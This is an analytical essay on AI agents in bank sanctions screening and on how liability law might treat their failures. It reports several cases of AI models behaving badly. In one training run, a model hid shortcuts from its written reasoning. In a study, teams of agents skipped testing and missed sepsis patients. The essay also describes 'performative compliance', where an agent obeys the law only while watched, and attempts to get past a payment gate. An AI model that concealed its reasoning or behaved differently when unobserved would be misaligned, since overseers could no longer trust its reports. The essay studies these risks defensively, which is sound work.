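Most compliance agents write an explanation for every decision. Chernakov and colleagues, who built an agent that searches for bad news about customers, argue that its written justifications provide "defensible evidence of due diligence". The justifications are useful evidence of which facts the agent cited, and a reviewer can check those facts quickly, but they may not show why the agent acted.

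An AI agent's explanations aren't proof of how it reached its decision. A language model writes an explanation by generating words that fit what came before, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. Training can make explanations less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. According to the safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

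That was a small run and not part of any product, and there is no obvious reason for a model that clears alerts to hide anything. The more ordinary, practical danger is that if a bank tells its vendor to make the agent's explanations look better to examiners, the vendor's training may improve the explanations without changing the decisions.

A better way to find out what drove a decision is to change one fact and run the file again. If the agent wrote that it cleared Haddad because his nationality differed, the bank can change the file so the nationalities match. If the agent still clears him, the difference probably wasn't the reason. The bank would need to run each version several times, because the answers can vary by chance.

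### When several agents share the work

Vendors increasingly split a case among several AI agents. One might search the sanctions list, another read the customer's documents and a third write the case file. Each can do its own job properly without any of them detecting that the list search returned nothing because the connection had failed.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with five Claude models from Anthropic. In one experiment, they asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Sometimes a single agent wrote the program, and sometimes a manager agent divided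 the work among eight coder agents running on the same model.

The teams generally chose less safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The main cause appears to have been diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles, the gap was smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained it less clearly.

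In the sepsis teams, having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked well for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent.

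Nobody has shown that this carries over to sanctions screening. The experiments used only Claude models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals. But a bank faces a similar conflict between catching listed people and saving labour, and the remedy is easy to try. The bank could make one agent responsible for the complete case, with the power to hold the payment, and then use seeded test cases to check whether fewer true matches get through.

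### Separating judgement from authority

A growing number of researchers propose going further by letting the agent investigate and recommend, but having separate, ordinary software decide whether the action can go ahead. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* contains one of the most detailed designs.

In this design, the agent can't make a payment directly. It submits a structured request with details such as the amount, recipient and route. Software with fixed rules checks the request against the agent's mandate, the current policy and any approvals it needs. If the request passes, the software issues a short-lived digital permit that works only once and only for that exact request. The payment system checks the permit before it moves any money, so a request fails if it is changed after approval. The software also records a reason code for its decision. Another system can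 reproduce this code exactly, which isn't true of the agent's explanation.

Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 prepared cases, including 36 attempts to get round the rules. With no separate check, all 36 attempts succeeded. When the system checked the rules before the payment but didn't tie the approval to the exact request, 20 succeeded, including those that swapped the recipient after the check or reused an approval. With the full design, none succeeded, and all 8 legitimate requests still went through.

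The test shows that the mechanism does what it should, but it shows little about how well it would work in a bank. The researchers wrote both the software and the attacks, and the test didn't include a language model. They didn't test stolen keys, a compromised checking system or the manual route for outages.

A gate like this might have approved the payment to Haddad, because the amount, the recipient and the route were all exactly what the customer had asked for. The mistake was judging that the recipient wasn't on the list, and fixed rules can correct that only if the bank finds one that bears on it. For example, the gate could refuse any clearance based on an outdated list, or one where the birth dates match. It could also refuse a clearance that contradicts the agent's own findings, which would have stopped most of the listed people whom Qwen's model let through in Huyut's test. But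 that rule couldn't stop a clearance when the agent's findings also say that Abdurrahman is a different name.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives a banking example of a simpler division: a fraud agent may investigate alone but needs human approval for anything irreversible. Applied strictly to sanctions, this rule would require a person to approve every clearance, because money that has reached Dubai rarely comes back. The bank would then be paying for 50 analysts again. If the bank held risky payments for a day, it could reverse a clearance during that time, and people could concentrate on those payments.

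de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, add a different kind of check. The researchers, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, point out that every agent can pass its own tests while the agents together produce an unacceptable result. In their example, several lending agents each treat equal credit scores equally, but the scores are lower for people with short credit histories, so the bank as a whole turns away too many of them. Their proposal is to compare the overall pattern of decisions with the expected one and to reduce the agents' authority automatically when the two drift apart.

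Monitoring the pattern of an agent's stated reasons could help reveal screening failures. Five missed matches would go unnoticed among a million alerts. But if an update makes the agent treat Turkish spellings as different names, it will also start clearing thousands of innocent people for that reason instead of their birth dates. Nobody would complain about those clearances, because they are correct, but the change in stated reasons would be easy to see on a chart. The evidence for this method is still thin. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues ran two simulations, and in the one they constructed to study drift, monitoring the pattern gave an earlier warning than waiting for prohibited outcomes. They don't claim that the method works in a real bank or that Santander uses it.

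## Should firms with well-tested AI controls face less liability?

Banks with well-tested AI controls should probably face lower penalties, but not zero. The reduction should depend on the results of a bank's tests and reviews and on whether it reports its breaches. The economic case for some reduction is strong, because a bank that pays in full for every breach it discovers may do better by not looking. The main argument against is that regulators may end up rewarding programmes that are well documented but do little in practice. Other scholars would make vendors and developers share the liability, or build AI agents that refuse to break the law. Neither proposal settles how to treat a bank whose well-tested agent causes a breach by mistake.

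### Is anyone to blame?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning blame. We hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control it and predict what it will do. If its behaviour comes from what it has learned, perhaps nobody could have predicted a particular act, so it seems unfair to blame anybody for it. An AI agent that takes Abdurrahman Haddad and Abd al-Rahman Haddad for two different men fits this description quite well, because no programmer wrote a rule to separate the two spellings and no manager at the bank chose one.

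Matthias was concerned with a gap in moral responsibility. Strict liability under American civil sanctions law avoids this gap, but it matters more where penalties depend on knowledge or intent, as FinCEN's large ones do. *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, a working paper on company law, warns that AI may cause harm without any person or company having the required state of mind. It suggests that the law may eventually focus on the company and treat managers' personal fault as marginal.

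One reply is that firms can expect an AI system to behave unpredictably. Blycha and colleagues point out that in negligence law, a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. A bank knows that its agent will probably miss some listed people, even if it can't know which ones.

Another reply is that an organisation can be at fault even if no individual is. American courts usually attribute an employee's actions and thoughts to the company, under a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). Diamantis (2021) explains in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that this fails when a company divides work so that every employee is innocent but the combined result is misconduct. He cites *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which a bank had not reported a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank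 knew everything its employees collectively knew, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

Scholars have suggested several ways to decide what a company as a whole "intended". One is to ask whether an average company of similar size and structure would have had the guilty state of mind in the same circumstances. That comparison is weak while AI controls are new, because a bank that doesn't test its agents properly will look normal if few others do. Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, would instead infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or software caused it. For example, a bank that adjusted its agent after every complaint about a false match but never checked for missed matches would look indifferent to the missed ones.

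### Treating the agent as an employee

Diamantis argues that there is a gap in liability even before the question of fault arises. Liability usually requires that the defendant did something, and companies legally act through their employees. Software is neither an employee nor a person that anyone can sue. In 2015 a factory robot in Michigan killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he couldn't simply argue that one of them had killed her and had to find an earlier careless act that had led to her death. Diamantis warns that a company can reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, and may therefore automate work even when doing so isn't otherwise worthwhile.

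To close the gap, Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm's acts as the acts of any company that has substantial control over it and takes a substantial share of its benefits. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) describes this as a form of employment, in which the company would be liable just as it is for a human employee. The example bank easily meets both conditions. It decides which alerts the agent may clear, can switch the agent off, and saves the labour of nearly 50 people.

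The vendor might meet them too, since it updates the agent and earns fees from it. Diamantis concedes that working out how much each company controlled and benefited from the agent would be expensive, and the results would be hard to predict. But a simple rule, such as a dollar threshold for benefits, would encourage companies to restructure their contracts to fall just outside it.

Under this theory, the firm is responsible for everything its AI does, but a prosecutor or plaintiff would still have to prove fault wherever the law requires it. Diamantis rejects general strict liability for algorithms, arguing that it would discourage innovation and still leave open which company an algorithm belongs to. OFAC's existing rules are therefore already tougher than his proposal, and the theory would make more difference to money-laundering penalties. The theory is also far from settled. *Vicarious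 Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for any model of this kind and concludes that most available models fail them.

### Why full liability can discourage monitoring

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that strict liability can discourage care, even though a bank that pays for every breach has a reason to prevent them. Monitoring reduces the number of breaches, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of those that remain, for instance by obtaining the firm's own records. If the increase in detection outweighs the reduction in breaches, monitoring raises the firm's expected fines. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared possible remedies for this problem.

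Suppose a bank without monitoring commits 10 breaches, each with a 10% chance of leading to a $1 million fine. With monitoring, it commits only 6, but each has a 30% chance of leading to a fine.

| What the bank does | Breaches | Chance of a fine for each | Fine | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | 10 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Monitors | 6 | 30% | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 |
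| Monitors, and self-disclosure halves the fine | 6 | 30% | $500,000 | $900,000 |

The bank that monitors prevents 4 breaches but can expect to pay $800,000 more in fines, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine makes this worse. At $10 million per breach, the bank would expect to pay $8 million more. The same thing happens in Arlen and Kraakman's example, where monitoring cuts five wrongs to three but raises the chance of detection from a fifth to a half, so expected fines rise by half.

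Halving the fine for breaches that the bank reports narrowly reverses the result. (The table assumes that the bank finds and reports every breach that would lead to a fine.) Monitoring now saves the bank $100,000, so it pays only if it costs less than that. If it costs $300,000, the discount has to be more than 61% for monitoring to pay. That is large but not unrealistic, since OFAC's base penalty for the example bank's 5 missed matches is 62.5% lower if the bank discloses them.

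A discount can also let a firm pay less than the harm it causes. If each breach does $300,000 of harm to society, the 6 remaining breaches do $1.8 million of harm, but the bank that monitors and reports expects to pay only half of that. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a firm should bear the full cost of the wrongs its business produces, because otherwise its services will be too cheap and it will do too much risky business.

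They therefore propose a "composite" regime. Penalties start high and fall for firms that monitor, investigate and report properly, but never below the harm divided by the chance of detection. For the bank that monitors, this minimum is $300,000 ÷ 0.3, or $1 million per detected breach. If the bank that doesn't monitor pays $300,000 ÷ 0.1, or $3 million per detected breach, its expected penalties total $3 million, compared with $1.8 million for the bank that does. Monitoring now reduces expected penalties by $1.2 million, exactly the harm that the 4 avoided breaches would have done. Charging careless firms more gives the bank the right incentive without discounting careful firms' penalties below the cost of the harm.

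Arlen and Kraakman were mainly writing about employees, who may behave better if they expect their employer to catch them. Monitoring an AI agent has no such effect, so the bank prevents breaches only if it finds a fault and fixes it. Strict liability already encourages the bank to test an agent on planted names before launch, because it makes future breaches expensive. Such testing reveals no real breaches, since no payment has gone out yet. But when the bank reopens last year's clearances, it may find breaches that nobody else would have discovered. Strict liability gives the bank a reason not to look, so a discount does the most good when it rewards this kind of review.

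Even planted tests carry some risk for the bank, because they leave a record of faults it knew about. A bank that keeps using an agent after it fails a test deserves a harsher penalty. But if regulators treat a failed test as worse than no test, banks will avoid testing.

### From a discount to a safe harbour

A safe harbour goes further than a discount by protecting a firm completely if it meets certain conditions. American states tried this with pollution in the 1990s. According to Arlen and Kraakman, at least 18 of them had some form of legal privilege for companies' internal environmental audits by the end of 1996, and some gave immunity for violations that a company found, disclosed and corrected. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), cites a proposal for similar protection from criminal liability, in which a company could apply for "amnesty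 status" and would get it if its compliance programme was satisfactory. A modern equivalent would be a certificate for a bank's AI agent that protected the bank from penalties when the agent failed.

Since September 2025, British law has held a large organisation criminally liable if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In the United States, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025 to protect AI developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. FinCEN's proposed leniency for banks with well-designed anti-money-laundering programmes would come closer to a safe harbour for AI controls, though it wouldn't cover sanctions penalties.

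None of these schemes depends directly on how often a control fails. The firm has to show good procedures, good design or adequate disclosure, and these may or may not lead to fewer breaches.

### Cosmetic compliance

Krawiec argues that there is little evidence that compliance programmes reduce misconduct, and that they may largely be window dressing. The signs of a good programme are easy to imitate, and courts and regulators have trouble judging whether one really works, especially after something has gone wrong. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore set up a programme to protect itself without changing its conduct. Honest firms spend money on compliance they don't need, because the law treats firms without it more harshly.

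The American sentencing guidelines that Krawiec discusses define an effective programme as one that the company has reasonably designed, implemented and enforced, so that it will generally prevent and detect crime. Under the guidelines, a failure to stop the crime in question does not by itself show that the programme was ineffective, which is reasonable because no control catches everything. But the court then has to judge the rest of the programme largely from documents and testimony, much of which the company supplies.

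Nearly two decades later, Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, was still criticising "extraordinarily generous sentencing credits for compliance plans that have failed". Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, also oppose exempting a firm just because it adopted a programme that appears effective. Arlen has thus argued that the law should reward monitoring but shouldn't excuse firms for having a programme. These positions are compatible because a firm can earn a lower penalty for finding and reporting breaches and still be liable for them.

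Krawiec was writing mostly about ethics codes and training, but an AI agent could be even more convincing window dressing because it writes a tidy file for every alert. Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor, raised a related concern about older software in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). Programmers have to interpret a legal duty to turn it into code, and the finished product hides both their choices and the uncertainty behind them. A matching threshold of 85, for example, determines which listed people the bank will never examine, even though it looks like a technical setting. If regulators give credit for owning such a product, they reward the bank for a choice that a vendor may have made and that nobody at the bank has questioned.

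### Sharing liability with vendors and developers

Under today's contracts, the vendor usually loses little when its agent misses someone, so it has less reason than the bank to look for missed matches. One answer is to make the vendor pay part of the penalty. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes scholars' proposals to hold developers, deployers or users liable for an agent's wrongs, much as employers are liable for those of their staff. Diamantis's test could have a similar effect, since more than one company may control an agent and benefit from it.

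Dividing liability among the developer, the vendor and the bank is difficult. Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap", in which technical systems can confirm which agent acted but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or company and checking its authority each time it acts. This would make it much easier to find the right defendants. But each defendant's share should depend on whether the agent missed Haddad because of the developer's model, the vendor's instructions or the bank's own data, and a registry can't show that.

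They also warn that strict liability for companies that use agents would hold back adoption if those companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Sanctions law, which already imposes strict liability, offers a partial test. It has evidently not stopped hundreds of institutions from adopting Nasdaq Verafin's agents, though it may have kept some from letting the agents decide alone.

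### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, not only on the companies behind them. They argue that an agent should be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to take illegal actions for them. At least in high-stakes settings, the law would also require developers to design agents to comply. Earlier scholars assumed that someone would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can now read and reason about ordinary legal texts and could consult lawyers in hard cases.

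They worry most about governments, where officials' legal immunities weaken the threat of lawsuits and an agent that obeyed every order could help a tyrant. They present the idea as a complement to liability. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to develop it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

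Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the proposal to give AI agents legal duties without legal personhood coherent. The proposal is more doubtful technically, because an agent may obey the law during tests and break it when oversight weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Krawiec describes the same problem in firms.

In sanctions screening, designing the agent to follow the law would help most against bad instructions. If a manager told the agent to escalate only as many alerts as the team could handle, the agent could refuse. It could also refuse to remove a listed name from a payment message. Employees of several large banks removed such names in the 2000s to get payments past American screening.

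It would not have stopped the payment to Haddad, because the agent was mistaken about who he was, not willing to break the law. Stricter obedience wouldn't solve this either. An agent that refused every payment that had any chance of being illegal would escalate almost all of them and save the bank little labour. Sanctions laws can also conflict. For example, an EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so somebody still has to decide which law the agent should follow.

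### The same breach at two banks

Suppose two banks use the same agent, and each lets through 5 prohibited payments of $150,000 in a year. The careful bank tested the agent on 300 planted names before launch and after every update, but none of its tests covered payments that leave out part of a listed person's name. It later found the 5 payments by rechecking the riskiest payments the agent had cleared, and reported them to OFAC. The careless bank never tested the agent, and OFAC discovered its prohibited payments. The table uses OFAC's base penalties and assumes neither case is egregious.

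| Rule | Careful bank | Careless bank |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with no credit | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The agent's acts count as the bank's, but only fault leads to a penalty | Probably nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Credit for self-disclosure, as at OFAC | $375,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Safe harbour for tested controls | Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Bank and vendor split the penalty by fault | Vendor pays most of it | Bank pays a large share |
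| Law-following agent | No change | No change |

Strict liability with no credit for care seems unfair to the careful bank. Its defenders would reply that careful banks benefit over the years by having fewer breaches, but that holds only if OFAC also finds the careless bank's breaches. Suppose the penalty is $1 million and OFAC has a 10% chance of finding them. The careless bank's expected penalty is then $100,000, while a careful bank that finds and reports its own breaches pays the full $1 million.

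Credit for self-disclosure narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The careful bank pays $375,000, so looking and reporting is cheaper than not looking only if OFAC would otherwise have had a better than 37.5% chance of finding the payments. That threshold falls to about 20% if OFAC would have considered the careless bank's case egregious, or to about 19% if OFAC instead halves the careful bank's penalty again, as it did for TradeStation. A bank that has found the payments has a further reason to report them, since hiding them could turn an innocent breach into a wilful one, but a bank that never looked doesn't face that risk. The best way to encourage banks to look is probably to impose higher penalties for undisclosed breaches when the bank did no testing, as Arlen and Kraakman's approach suggests.

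Under the safe harbour, by contrast, the careful bank pays nothing, so the 5 payments give it little financial reason to add partial names to its tests unless its protection depends on doing so. A fault requirement has a similar weakness, though a bank that knew about the gap and left it open would be at fault the next time.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether regulators can tell a good control from a bad one. If they can't, strict liability has a big advantage, because it doesn't require them to. Arlen and Kraakman accept that duties to monitor work badly if courts set the standard too low or apply it unpredictably. Krawiec's doubts are convincing for ethics codes, whose effects are very hard to measure, but less so for sanctions screening. Regulators could base any credit on the share of listed people that a bank's control misses in planted tests like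 the FCA's, and a good result would be much harder to fake than a policy manual.

People who agree about measurement may still disagree about who should pay. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. For a fault in the product, that is usually the vendor. If one person needs a week to write good tests for partial names, 100 banks would together spend about two working years writing tests that their vendor could write once. The bank can more easily notice that the birth dates in its records never reach the agent, and the developer can announce a change of model at almost no cost. Making the bank pay for everything would still work if its contracts let it recover the right share, but few banks can get vendors to agree to that.

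Compensation matters less in cases of missed sanctions matches than in most debates about AI liability. OFAC penalties mainly serve to deter violations, and most of the money goes to the government, although part of some penalties funds payments to victims of state-sponsored terrorism. Victims who sue a bank under American anti-terrorism law generally have to prove that it knowingly helped the attackers, so they are the people most likely to lose out if what an AI agent read doesn't count as the bank's knowledge.

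False matches have an obvious victim. If the agent wrongly freezes the money of Abd al-Rahim Haddad, who merely has a similar name, his loss is the same whether the bank tested the agent 300 times or not at all. A safe harbour that covered private claims would leave him to bear the loss from the bank's mistake. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting any credit for good testing to the penalties a bank owes the government.
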